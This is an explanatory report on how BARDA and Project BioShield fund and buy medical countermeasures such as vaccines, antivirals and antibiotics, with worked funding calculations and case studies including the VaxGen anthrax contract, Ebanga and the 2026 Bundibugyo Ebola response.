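# BARDA as a funder of AI-accelerated medical countermeasures

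## What BARDA is and why governments pay for countermeasures

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is an agency of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that Congress created in 2006. It pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for pandemics and for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, and it buys some of the resulting products. Its funding for fiscal 2026 is about $1.8 billion, according to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, published by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

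Artificial intelligence may help someone carry out a biological attack, but it may also help scientists find and develop medicines sooner. BARDA is a large public buyer of defences against such attacks, so its spending is one of the few ways a government can influence which of these effects comes first. Whether the money can favour defence depends on what BARDA may pay for, at what stage it steps in, and how much AI can shorten the time between a promising molecule and a usable dose.

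### Why companies do not develop countermeasures unaided

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, diagnostic test or device for use against a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat or a pandemic. The exact boundaries remain unsettled (Elbe, 2014, *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*), but the term usually refers to products that a government could give to a large population in an emergency.

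Few of these products have ordinary customers. Smallpox is an extreme case because the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, so a smallpox drug has no smallpox patients to treat. The obvious customer is the US government, which wants a drug because it cannot rule out the virus's return. The antiviral tecovirimat (brand name TPOXX) came out of a biodefence initiative that the government launched in 2002, according to the review *Tecovirimat*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in July 2018 (*A narrative review of pox*), sixteen years after the initiative began. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* reports that the drug's maker, SIGA Technologies, has supplied two million treatment courses to the federal government's reserve of medicines.

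Demand can also arise suddenly from an unexpected disease, which companies cannot plan for in their sales forecasts. The smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS was suddenly needed against mpox, a related disease, and BARDA now plans to replace the doses used in that outbreak.

The costs are much easier to foresee. In *Strengthening the US Medical Countermeasure Enterprise for Biological Threats*, Ravi and Adalja (2017) estimate that taking a product from laboratory to licence usually costs close to a billion dollars and can take a decade or longer, with the late stages the most expensive. This is a round figure from a policy paper, and individual products will cost much more or much less. Suppose a company would earn $3 billion if a certain outbreak happened, and the chance of that outbreak during the life of its patent is one in ten. The expected revenue is $300 million, which would not cover even half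 the estimated cost, so a sensible board would invest in a cancer drug instead.

For society, though, a ready countermeasure is valuable even in years when nobody needs it, because it still protects people. No patient or insurer pays for that protection, so governments are left to fund it. For Ebola and other viral haemorrhagic fevers, the US government is often the only source of experimental products, or one of very few, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), a five-year spending estimate from the part of HHS that contains BARDA.

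A company that has spent years on a product for a single customer faces the risk that the customer's next budget won't cover it. ASPR warns that products without a commercial outlet "may be lost" if the stockpile cannot afford to take them over. Elbe argues that manufacturers, in turn, work to persuade governments to buy in bulk, and describes how Britain bought enough of the influenza drug Tamiflu for half its population and later raised the target to 80 per cent. A market failure justifies public money in general, but it does not settle how much of any given product a government should buy.

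### From the anthrax letters to BARDA

The United States began to stockpile medicines for civilians before it had a reliable way of getting new ones made. In 1999 Congress told the Clinton administration to set up a national pharmaceutical stockpile, at first with $51 million, as Elbe recounts. The reserve grew fast after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax mailings that soon followed that autumn. The government renamed it the Strategic National Stockpile in 2003, and by 2008 its contents were worth $3.5 billion.

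Governments could not stockpile countermeasures for many threats because nobody manufactured them. Congress responded with the *Project BioShield Act of 2004*, which became law on 21 July of that year. Project BioShield came with $5.6 billion. According to Elbe, the reasoning was that a believable promise to buy in bulk would draw drug companies into a market they had avoided. This is an example of pull funding, which is money paid for results, such as a promised purchase or a prize.

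A promise of that kind provides no money for the large trials and manufacturing process a company must fund before it has anything to deliver. Ravi and Adalja identify this late stage as a historic bottleneck. Push funding addresses this problem by paying toward the cost of research and development whether or not a product results, so the government shares the loss when a candidate fails.

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of December 2006 created BARDA to concentrate on the late-stage development, manufacturing and purchase of medical countermeasures. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) attributes the law both to the reorganisation of homeland security after 2001 and the hurricanes of 2005, and to an avian influenza scare in 2005 that exposed how poorly prepared state and local health departments were. Many of the act's provisions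 lapsed in 2023.

The U.S. Code's *Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority* section defines this stage, advanced development, as activities that mostly come after basic research and preclinical work and that relate to making the product on a commercial scale, in a form that satisfies the regulator. These include testing for approval, the design of animal models for that testing, improvements to shelf life, and spare manufacturing capacity for emergencies. The section also lets BARDA support research tools, including computer software, and pay prizes for innovation. BARDA can therefore legally fund work well before a clinical trial, although Congress built it mainly for later-stage work.

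In August 2026, nine teams won $2.5 million each in a BARDA competition for antivirals that work against several related viruses, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). BARDA also raised the total on offer from $100 million to $150 million. The prize counts as pull funding, but so far BARDA has rewarded promising approaches, and the winners will spend the money on early laboratory studies, so push and pull funding can overlap in practice.

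### One drug's passage through the agencies

Normally, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, supports discovery and early development. BARDA then takes over the most promising candidates and pays for late-stage trials and manufacturing. The FDA reviews the evidence. BARDA makes the first purchase with BioShield money, and the Strategic National Stockpile later becomes responsible for storing the product and replacing it when it expires.

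According to NIH's *Ebanga®* page, scientists at its infectious disease institute, NIAID, developed the antibody in Ebanga, an Ebola treatment that stops the virus from binding to receptors on human cells. NIAID licensed the antibody to Ridgeback Biotherapeutics, which helped fund and run the clinical testing, according to Emergent BioSolutions. Emergent joined Ridgeback in 2022 to manufacture and sell the drug. The FDA approved Ebanga for disease caused by one species of the virus, Zaire ebolavirus.

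BARDA's main contract came after that approval, in August 2023. Precision Vaccinations' *$704 Million Awarded for Advanced Ebola Treatment* describes a ten-year contract with about $121 million for advanced development and options to buy up to $583 million of the drug over five years. The development money is push funding, and the purchase options are pull funding. BARDA need not exercise the options, so $704 million is the contract's maximum value.

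Governments may need to pay for a drug's development even after it is licensed, because a process that makes enough for a trial may be far too small for an epidemic, and moving production to a new manufacturer means proving that the product has not changed. CIDRAP's *Emergent BioSolutions awarded BARDA contract for Ebola treatment* reported that when BARDA later exercised a $41.9 million option, the work included engineering the active ingredient, validating the larger process and testing long-term stability. For planned treatments against Ebola, Marburg and Sudan viruses, BARDA has described a single BioShield contract that would cover the work from final development to delivery. The finished drug would go either to the stockpile or to a store that the manufacturer manages.

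ASPR expects the last handoff, Ebanga's transfer to the stockpile, to happen in fiscal 2027, but its projection of the stockpile's costs includes no money for the drug until 2029, when it includes $100 million. Ebanga is one of up to eleven products due to transfer between 2026 and 2029, and each adds a permanent cost for replacing stock.

Funding for the early research that BARDA builds on may also fall. In early 2026, CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* summarised reporting by *Nature* that NIAID staff expect the institute to give biodefence and pandemic preparedness a lower priority. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget had gone to emerging diseases and to biological, chemical and radiation threats. ASPR acknowledges in its five-year estimate that its figures for NIH are too high because of this change in priorities.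 If NIH's laboratories produce fewer candidates, BARDA will have fewer to develop, and the shortage would show only some years later. Some NIH money may also bypass BARDA, because under the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with NIAID, defence officials will award contracts for countermeasures using funds that NIH transfers to them.

### ASPR and PHEMCE

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the part of HHS that leads the federal medical response to emergencies. It became a full operating division of HHS in 2023. Both BARDA and the stockpile sit within ASPR, so a product that moves from BARDA to the stockpile stays in the same agency but moves to a different budget.

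The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) is a committee structure spanning several agencies. HHS set it up in 2006, and Congress wrote it into law in 2019. ASPR (2026) describes how it works in an August article. The Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies assess which deliberate attacks are plausible, while other specialists consider where new diseases might emerge. The threats that pose the greatest risk to national security become priority threats. ASPR and PHEMCE then use these to set requirements, meaning the kinds and quantities of product the country should have, which guide what BARDA develops and buys.

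PHEMCE influences priorities but has no budget of its own. Its members estimate that countermeasures will need $66.9 billion across HHS from fiscal 2025 to 2029, though ASPR states that the estimate does not replace the president's budget request. BARDA currently has only $1.8 billion a year. By Ravi and Adalja's figure for development costs, a year of that funding would take fewer than two products from the laboratory to a licence. BARDA can support more because NIH pays for much of the early work and companies bear some of the later costs.

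### Products for one threat and products for many

A 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo ebolavirus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda exposed the weakness of countermeasures built for a single pathogen. BARDA had already helped bring a vaccine, ERVEBO, and two antibody treatments, Ebanga and Inmazeb, to approval, but all three were for the related Zaire species. ASPR (2026) acknowledged in a June statement that no vaccine or treatment had FDA approval against Bundibugyo.

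Threat-agnostic products, which are designed to work against many pathogens or to be adapted quickly to an unknown one, are an attempt to escape this problem. BARDA had examples of both available. MBP134, an experimental antibody treatment from its partnership with Mapp Biopharmaceutical, had shown activity against several Ebola species in preclinical studies and had completed a first safety trial in people. ASPR could therefore support sending doses for compassionate use and for a randomised trial. For a vaccine, BARDA asked companies to adapt the technology behind ERVEBO, which uses a different virus as a carrier, to target Bundibugyo.

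The head start was limited. Trials still had to show whether MBP134 worked in patients. In November, more than four months after ASPR's statement, expert groups recommended adding two vaccine candidates to a trial already under way in Congo, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). No one had previously tested a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus during an outbreak.

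PHEMCE has shifted its plans accordingly. Threat-agnostic products, products for several threats and work on emerging diseases together make up about 65 per cent of its five-year estimate. But ASPR says that better broad-spectrum antivirals, and drugs that treat a dangerous syndrome whatever its cause, are under-represented in the pipeline. This gap matters even more for deliberate attacks than for natural outbreaks, because an attacker who knows what a stockpile contains has a reason to choose a threat it doesn't cover.

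BARDA also intends to fund AI methods that speed up countermeasure development. This could be a case of differential development, which means deliberately speeding up defensive technologies relative to the dangerous ones they protect against. An AI system that shortens the search for an antiviral qualifies if the drug reaches people sooner and the system gives little help to anyone planning harm. Shortening the search is not enough on its own, because the same advance could spread to attackers while the drug waits years for trials and a factory.

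## How Project BioShield guarantees a buyer

Under Project BioShield, the government promises to buy a company's medical countermeasure before the company has a product to sell. Several officials must act before the promise becomes a contract, and the company receives much of the money only when it delivers the product.

### From a listed threat to a contract

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must continually assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents and decide which of them threaten the US population seriously enough to affect national security. This decision is called a material threat determination. For each agent that receives one, HHS then assesses how exposure would affect public health and decides whether the country needs a countermeasure.

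A determination does not commit the government to buy anything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Project Bioshield* (2007) that in BioShield's early years, Homeland Security's findings did not rank the agents by risk, and ASPR alone decided which products to buy first.

ASPR and PHEMCE then set a requirement for a type and quantity of product. Before HHS commits BioShield money to a product, it must work out how many doses the stockpile needs and whether a manufacturer could deliver them within ten years. It must also consider whether the product has a significant commercial market. Congress did not exclude products that do, so BARDA can use BioShield to buy an ordinary hospital antibiotic, as it did in 2026.

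HHS may buy a product that the FDA has approved or authorised for emergency use. It may also buy one still in development if there is enough data to support a reasonable conclusion that it will qualify for approval within ten years (originally eight). The risk of failure over that period is high. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine five to eight years from completion has only about a 30 per cent chance of succeeding.

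If no suitable product exists, the Secretaries of HHS and Homeland Security can ask the President to issue a public call for one. Their proposal should give the number of doses, the minimum safety and effectiveness, and an estimated price, where possible. The call can include a commitment to use BioShield money for the first product that meets the conditions, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". This is weaker than a guarantee because the purchase depends on Congress having provided the money.

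HHS negotiates the contract and must notify Congress of each decision to spend BioShield money on a product. In 2007, according to GAO, a purchase also needed the President's approval.

### Delivery and payment

A first contract can run for five years, or up to ten if HHS decides the work is difficult enough. The company must seek FDA approval on an agreed timetable unless HHS waives this requirement.

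HHS generally pays nothing until the company delivers an acceptable part of the order. Congress has allowed two exceptions, according to the U.S. Code as it stood in 2024. HHS may advance up to 10 per cent of the contract's value, which the company must repay if it fails to perform. HHS may also pay 5 per cent for each milestone the company reaches, up to half the contract's value, and the company keeps that money even if the product later fails.

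Milestone payments make a BioShield contract partly push funding, because the company receives them for progress rather than finished doses. Congress added them in December 2006. Before that, a company had to finance nearly all the work itself or find the money elsewhere.

HHS can pay a lower price for doses delivered before approval and make up the difference if the FDA approves the product before the contract ends. It can also pay the manufacturer to store the doses or to keep spare production capacity in the United States. A contract may also make the manufacturer the government's only supplier for a set period, which protects it from a rival that finishes a similar product later.

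### How large the promise must be

Suppose a product costs $300 million to develop, has a 30 per cent chance of success and has no private market. If companies attempted ten such products, they would spend $3 billion and could expect three successes. Each success would have to bring in $1 billion above its production cost for the companies to break even. In general, the purchase must cover the production cost plus the development cost divided by the chance of success.

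Push funding reduces the cost that the company has to recover. If BARDA pays half of the $300 million, the company risks $150 million, and a purchase worth $500 million above production cost is enough. The government's expected cost is $300 million either way. With purchase alone, it has a 30 per cent chance of paying $1 billion. With push funding, it pays $150 million for certain and has a 30 per cent chance of paying another $500 million. If the product fails, push funding leaves the government with half of the $300 million loss, which the company would otherwise bear alone.

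The two methods are no longer equal if the company has to wait for its money. Investors could have put the $300 million into something else, so they want a larger return the longer they wait. If that return is 10 per cent a year, a company that spends the money now and gets paid in five years needs $1.61 billion.

Doubt about the government has a similar effect. If investors see only an 80 per cent chance that the government will keep its promise, they treat $1 billion as if it were $800 million, so the promise has to rise to $1.25 billion. The full calculation is:

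required purchase = C × (1 + r)^t ÷ (p × q)

Here C is the company's share of the development cost, r is the annual return investors demand, t is the number of years they wait, p is the chance that the product succeeds, and q is the chance that the government pays for a successful product.

| Assumption | Purchase needed without push funding | Purchase needed if push funding covers half the cost |
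|---|---|---|
| Certain payment, no delay | $1.00 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Certain payment after five years | $1.61 billion | $0.81 billion |
| 80 per cent chance of payment, no delay | $1.25 billion | $0.63 billion |
| 80 per cent chance of payment after five years | $2.01 billion | $1.01 billion |

In the last row, a company with push funding needs about as large a promise as a company without it would need if payment were immediate and certain. The example somewhat exaggerates the effect of delay, because companies spread their spending over several years.

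This doubt raises the government's costs even if it always keeps its promises. If it relies only on a purchase, it must offer $2.01 billion, and with a 30 per cent chance of success it will pay about $600 million on average. If push funding covers half the cost, the average is about $450 million. Push funding is cheaper wherever investors distrust the government or demand a high return for waiting, because companies receive the money during development, with no risk of a broken promise.

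Investors have some reason for distrust. Congress meant BioShield's original $5.6 billion to last ten years, but it now decides the amount each year. It gave $780 million in fiscal 2022 and $825 million in 2025, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025), in which the industry group asked for $1 billion. A company starting a ten-year project cannot know whether the fund will have enough money when its product is ready. Congress also took back $25 million of the original fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, but that was less than half of one per cent, so the move to yearly funding matters far more.

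### The VaxGen contract

BioShield's first contract, the largest of its early years, failed. In November 2004 HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, with the first 25 million due within two years.

The licensed vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and a booster every year. NIAID wanted a new one that needed no more than three doses. Since 2002 it had been paying two companies, VaxGen and Britain's Avecia, to develop candidates, so that one failure would not end the effort. These contracts reimbursed the companies' costs.

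HHS placed its order before that work was finished. VaxGen was at least a year from completing its phase 2 trials, which would have tested the dose and gathered more evidence on safety. It also had not shown that the vaccine stayed stable in storage, which a stockpiled product must do. NIAID officials told GAO they had thought it was too early for a BioShield purchase.

An HHS official put the chance of success at 80 to 90 per cent, while a senior figure at VaxGen put it at 10 to 15 per cent. Before production costs, the contract had an expected value of roughly $700 million to $790 million at the official's odds, but only about $90 million to $130 million at VaxGen's. The FDA estimated that developing a vaccine costs $500 million to $1.2 billion, so the contract looked generous to HHS but was a poor bet for VaxGen, which had to finance much of the remaining work.

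VaxGen's managers said they accepted because they expected HHS to be flexible about the deadline. In May 2006, HHS gave them two more years. But the price was fixed and HHS would pay only on delivery, so VaxGen had to find its own money to correct the vaccine's stability problem. The company never had more than 120 staff, and its chief scientific officer left during the trials.

The standard the vaccine had to meet also changed. In June 2005, seven months after the award, the FDA published draft guidance on emergency use of unapproved products. NIAID told GAO that the guidance described a product 85 to 90 per cent of the way to a licence, but NIAID had originally assumed about 30 per cent. Meanwhile HHS bought ten million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap. Because the FDA would authorise an unlicensed product only if no adequate approved alternative was available, this purchase made it less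 likely that anyone would use VaxGen's vaccine.

On 3 November 2006 the FDA blocked the next trial because VaxGen's data did not show that the vaccine was stable enough. VaxGen then missed the 18 December deadline for starting the trial, and HHS cancelled the contract the next day, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006).

The VaxGen case can't cleanly show whether purchase promises work, because HHS ordered too early and did not settle what it needed, and those mistakes could have ruined any contract. HHS disputed several of GAO's findings, although it broadly accepted the recommendations. Still, the case showed that a promised purchase removes the risk that nobody will buy a successful product but leaves the company with the risk that development will fail. A large drugmaker might have had the staff and cash to fix the vaccine, but Fierce Biotech's *U.S.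 cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* observed that BioShield had attracted small companies instead of the large ones its designers wanted.

Payment on delivery protected public money. The Congressional Research Service counted the contract's value as available for other purchases after the cancellation. The government mainly lost time, and five years after the anthrax letters it still had no new vaccine.

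HHS cancelled VaxGen's contract on the same day that President George W. Bush signed the law that created BARDA and permitted milestone payments. Under the current terms, a company with a contract of that size could receive about $44 million for each milestone.

### Later purchases and the cefiderocol order

BioShield has had more success since. ASPR lists 13 products BARDA bought through the programme that have moved to the stockpile or should by 2029. They include treatments for anthrax, botulism, smallpox, Ebola and radiation injury, and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and Ebola.

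Companies will evidently finish products whose main customer is the US government. The effect of the purchase promise is harder to judge, because BARDA also paid development costs and a list of products that reached the stockpile leaves out those that failed.

In August 2026 BARDA placed its first order for cefiderocol, an antibiotic that the Japanese company Shionogi sells as Fetroja. The order was worth $36.9 million, according to CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*. Shionogi announced that its contract with BARDA, signed in April, provides $119 million initially and could reach $482 million with options.

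Cefiderocol already had paying customers. The FDA first approved it in 2019 for complicated urinary tract infections and a year later for certain kinds of pneumonia caught in hospital, according to Fierce Pharma's *Shionogi nabs initial $119M award from BARDA to establish US antibiotic plant*. BARDA wants it for resistant infections and as a possible treatment for plague and melioidosis, whose bacteria an attacker could use as weapons. The contract pays for studies of the drug against both diseases, work on its use in children with pneumonia, and plans to make it in the United States.

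The terms also differ greatly from VaxGen's. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a ten-year agreement under which the government reimburses costs and adds a fixed fee. If the plague studies cost more than Shionogi expects, the company will not have to cover the whole overrun itself.

A commercial market can greatly reduce what BioShield has to spend. In the earlier example, if ordinary sales would earn $600 million above production cost, the government would need to promise only $400 million instead of $1 billion. Ordinary sales also keep a factory running between government orders. But Shionogi had completed the original development of cefiderocol years before the order, so the order cannot have persuaded it to invent the drug. BARDA is paying for stock, a domestic supply and evidence on new uses. Those may be worth having, but buying them does little to show whether BioShield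 can still draw companies into products that nobody else will buy.

### Handing products to the stockpile

BioShield's money attracts a company, but once the product moves to the stockpile, the stockpile's annual budget has to keep the company in business.

ASPR completed two transfers in fiscal 2025 and expects up to eleven more by the end of fiscal 2029. It estimates the cost of replenishment as follows.

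| Transfer to the stockpile | Products | Cost, fiscal 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in 2025 | ANTHIM (anthrax), HBAT (botulism) | $644.1 million |
| In process | Leukine, Neulasta and Silverlon (radiation injury and burns), TPOXX capsules (smallpox) | $1,019.5 million |
| Due in 2026 | CYFENDUS (anthrax) | $150.0 million |
| Due in 2027 | Ebanga, ERVEBO and Inmazeb (Ebola), JYNNEOS (smallpox) | $909.1 million |
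| Due in 2028 | Intravenous TPOXX (smallpox) | $48.0 million |
| Due in 2029 | NUZYRA (anthrax) | $37.5 million |
| Total | 13 products | $2,808.2 million |

Elsewhere in the same document, ASPR puts the cost of transition and replenishment at $854 million. It does not explain the difference or say what period the smaller figure covers. The $2.8 billion looks more reliable as a five-year total, because the amounts for individual products add up to it and most of them appear again in ASPR's detailed spending plan for the stockpile. The $854 million may be a rough yearly cost, since the product amounts average $847 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but it could equally be left over from an earlier draft.

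Most of the cost falls in those last three years. Replenishing the 13 products would take about $142 million in fiscal 2026 and $784 million in 2027. The President's 2026 budget proposed $750 million for the entire stockpile, including about $400 million for upkeep and operations. The same budget in 2027 would not cover these products even if all of it went to replenishing them.

Even $2.8 billion would not buy everything that PHEMCE says the country needs. ASPR reduced its earlier estimates for CYFENDUS, JYNNEOS, Ebanga and Inmazeb because they were too high given past budgets or what manufacturers could produce. The new figures cover transfers and replacing current stock, but not the larger quantities in the official requirements.

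The transfers may also be running late. In its *2022-2026 PHEMCE Budget*, ASPR planned for ten products to be transferred by fiscal 2026. The latest plan lists two transfers completed in 2025, four in process and one more due in 2026, although the two editions may not count the same products.

Regular use outside the stockpile would reduce the waste. In 2007 GAO found that BioThrax doses worth about $123 million would expire in the following year. The Defense Department was vaccinating troops with the same product, so GAO recommended a shared inventory in which the military would use the oldest doses first. HHS and the Defense Department broadly agreed but pointed to legal and funding obstacles. This arrangement is not possible for a product like Ebanga, which has hardly any regular users in the United States.

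The handover gives a company another reason to put less value on the original promise. If the company needs $1 billion and expects $400 million of that from replacement orders, its investors must judge the stockpile's future budgets as well as BioShield's.

### Threats that nobody has listed

BioShield can ordinarily buy countermeasures against a pathogen only if Homeland Security has issued a material threat determination (MTD) for it. ASPR states that the money "can only be utilized to support threats with an MTD". BARDA also has no funding to buy products for emerging infectious diseases in general. It works on these diseases only when the work also concerns a threat with an MTD, pandemic influenza or a threat-agnostic technology.

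The list has changed little. By October 2007, Homeland Security had issued threat assessments for 13 agents, according to GAO. These included all ten biological threats that ASPR names in its 2026 plan. HHS has concentrated its spending on even fewer threats. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* reports that smallpox and anthrax supplies made up three-quarters of HHS's obligations for non-COVID-19 countermeasures in fiscal 2015 to 2021.

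This is a sensible way to prepare for attackers who must rely on familiar agents, but it is less suited to a world in which AI gives more people the knowledge to choose or alter a pathogen.

Homeland Security can add to the list, and the U.S. Code requires it to assess emerging threats as well as current ones. Officials can also list a variant of a known agent separately, as the 2007 list did with drug-resistant anthrax. But they have to identify an agent before they can list it. If they learn of it from an attack, a new determination can support buying later doses, but it comes too late to encourage a company to develop the product beforehand.

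The law may also allow BioShield to buy a product without a threat determination. Its definition of an eligible product includes anything the FDA has authorised for emergency use, and that part of the definition does not mention a threat determination. ASPR describes its own powers more narrowly. Even on the looser reading, the FDA would normally have to authorise the product before BioShield could buy it, so a company deciding whether to begin work could not count on the sale.

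A broad product offers a more practical route. BARDA can justify buying cefiderocol partly because of plague and melioidosis, which are on the list, and the same doses would be available against other bacteria the drug kills. BioShield could likewise buy an antiviral for its effect on a listed virus, even if it were most valuable against an unlisted relative. ASPR also plans to spend $75 million of BioShield money a year on what it calls rapid response capabilities, without tying this to a named agent. BARDA's Disease X programme, for unknown pathogens, supports threat-agnostic products more directly.

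These routes still favour products that work against something on the list. If AI halved the development cost in the earlier example, from $300 million to $150 million, the company would need a purchase worth $500 million instead of $1 billion. But if the drug worked only against an unlisted virus, BioShield could not promise any of that $500 million.

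## How BARDA pays companies to develop products

Besides promising purchases through BioShield, BARDA provides push funding in two main ways. It runs an open call for proposals that usually leads to an ordinary federal contract. It also signs flexible contracts with single companies or consortia. These are called other transaction agreements and are exempt from most federal procurement rules.

### The open call

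BARDA has kept a call for proposals open since 2008. The current version, BARDA's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026), is open to companies, universities and mixed teams until September 2028. It lists the areas in which they can apply, such as smallpox antivirals or treatments for radiation injury. Government laboratories can apply only after showing that nobody in the private sector can do the work. The funding does not cover buying finished products or building factories.

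In most areas, BARDA requires products to have reached a minimum level of maturity. A new influenza antiviral needs safety data from a phase 1 trial. It must also have outperformed oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in laboratory models and worked when given at least 48 hours after infection. An antibiotic should already have an open application with the FDA for human testing. BARDA is more flexible about drugs for Ebola and smallpox, and will consider earlier-stage candidates that greatly improve on existing treatments. It sends companies with less mature products to NIAID or, in some cases, to DRIVe, its own division for early and riskier technology.

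Applicants usually start with a phone call and then send a summary of up to 14 pages. BARDA has 120 days to say whether it is interested. If it is, the company writes a full proposal, with a technical part of up to 120 pages, and BARDA has another 120 days to respond. The two reviews can take eight months in total, and negotiations follow.

Reviewers give most weight to the product's relevance to BARDA's priorities, then to its scientific merit, then to the company's experience, and less to cost than to any of these. To judge relevance, they consider whether the product has "sustainable commercial value", since a drug with ordinary customers depends less on the stockpile's budget. BARDA refuses to fund gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

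A contract starts with a base period, followed by options for later work. The company proposes milestones at which BARDA will decide whether to continue. For a flexible vaccine technology, BARDA pays the company during the base period to take one vaccine from a genetic sequence to an FDA application for human trials in under six months. The options can cover a phase 1 trial, a vaccine against a second threat, and a vaccine against a threat "to be determined".

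BARDA alone decides whether to exercise an option, which limits its losses if a product fails. Suppose the base period costs $20 million, the options cost $80 million, and the product has a 30 per cent chance of passing the first milestone. If BARDA exercises the options only when the product passes, it would spend $44 million on average, compared with $100 million if it committed to the full amount at the start. The company can count on only the $20 million for the base period.

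BARDA expects applicants either to pay part of the cost or to accept reimbursement without a profit. A company that wants better terms has to justify them, for example by showing that it would gain nothing from the research. The more the work would strengthen a company's competitive position, the more the company should contribute. The company also needs an accounting system that can handle federal cost rules. Its monthly invoices list each employee's hours and pay rate. Federal money cannot cover salaries above a set limit.

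Federal law generally lets a contractor keep the inventions it makes with government research money, and the government receives a licence to use them. Applicants must disclose any patents or licences that could restrict the government's use of the results, and BARDA can require applicants to hand over certain data.

### Agreements for a whole portfolio

BARDA's statute defines other transactions as deals that are not procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements, according to the text published by FindLaw. BARDA and a company can therefore write many of their own terms. A company can get this kind of deal through the open call, because BARDA reserves the right to choose the type of award.

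A single agreement can fund several products. HHS (2016) signed one with The Medicines Company for a portfolio of antibiotics. HHS's *Genentech Umbrella Agreement* (2018) covered treatments for influenza, other infections, and exposure to sulfur mustard gas. If one product in a portfolio fails, the partners can move its money to another without starting a new competition.

A committee with two voting members from Genentech and two from the government oversaw the work. It reviewed progress, considered new products and recommended how to divide the money. If the members could not agree, they referred the matter to one senior manager from each side. Under an ordinary BARDA contract, the government can exercise an option alone, but here both sides had to agree on the work, the budget and each party's share of the cost. Either side could leave with 90 days' notice, and the government would reimburse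 Genentech's allowable costs.

The government's rights in the data depended mainly on who had paid for them.

| Who paid | Government's rights | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | Unlimited rights | Any use in the field of countermeasures |
| Both, through cost sharing | Government purpose rights | Use by the government, or by others on its behalf |
| Genentech alone, for confidential data | Limited rights | Research within the government |

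The agreement is inconsistent about the rights in the last row. Its definition of limited rights requires the government to get Genentech's permission to use the data for manufacturing, but the label that Genentech must put on the same data allows the government to use them to make products for the stockpile. In a shortage, lawyers would have to settle which applies.

Genentech keeps any invention it makes under the agreement if it reports the invention and applies for a patent on time. The government gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention non-commercially, or to have others do so on its behalf. The government can also make Genentech license the invention to another company if Genentech has not taken effective steps to bring it into use, or is not meeting a health or safety need. Federal patent law normally provides two more grounds, one of which concerns manufacturing in the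 United States. The government gets none of these rights to a drug that Genentech had invented and patented before the agreement.

### The RRPV consortium

An agreement with a consortium lets BARDA work with many companies under one set of terms. BARDA (2023) sought a firm to set up the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle (RRPV) alongside its open call. Cooper (2023) reported in *HHS BARDA Seeks Consortium to Manage Potential $10B Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle* that the RRPV could run for ten years and be worth up to $10 billion. Within that ceiling, BARDA can spend only what Congress provides.

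Advanced Technology International (ATI), the firm BARDA chose to manage the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle (RRPV), also manages the defence consortium on which BARDA modelled the RRPV. The government used that consortium in Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme, according to BDO's *BARDA Industry Day 2023 Innovative Partnering Opportunity for Product Developers*. ATI's *Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle (RRPV)* lists large and small companies, universities and non-profit research institutes among the RRPV's members. Only members can compete for awards, but ATI is still recruiting new ones.

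The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak shows how the consortium works in an emergency. Congo's health ministry confirmed the outbreak on 15 May. On 11 June, BARDA published *Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak Response Vaccines (BundiVx)* (2026), a request for vaccines based on the technology behind ERVEBO. Companies had three weeks to submit a full proposal, without first submitting a summary. They also had to accept the consortium's standard terms in advance, which left less to negotiate.

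BARDA expected to award about $75 million in total to one to three companies. The base period covers developing the manufacturing process through a full-scale trial run. Options then pay for up to 10,000 doses, the laboratory studies the FDA requires, a phase 1 trial and two further batches of up to 100,000 doses each. Government reviewers rate the proposals, putting the technical plan first and cost last. ATI assesses the budgets and signs the awards with the government's approval.

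Cost sharing is optional. BARDA expects unlimited rights in the data unless it agrees otherwise, and the company must supply material for testing to BARDA or a partner it chooses. The consortium's base agreement governs inventions. BARDA can also keep good proposals it does not fund immediately in an electronic "basket" for two years, so it could make another award without a new competition if its first choice failed. BARDA also uses the RRPV outside emergencies, as in its RAPID call for faster ways to make the ingredients of diagnostic tests.

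The speed of these agreements reduces oversight. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports that the Departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had committed at least $12.5 billion through other transaction agreements for COVID-19 by March 2021. Officials said they used them largely because they could award them quickly. GAO called for more transparency and closer oversight.

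### Help besides money

BARDA also offers its partners a network for animal studies, access to flexible factories, and advice on manufacturing, clinical trials, quality control and FDA approval. The network is particularly useful because few laboratories can safely infect animals with Ebola or anthrax, and a small company would struggle to find and supervise one.

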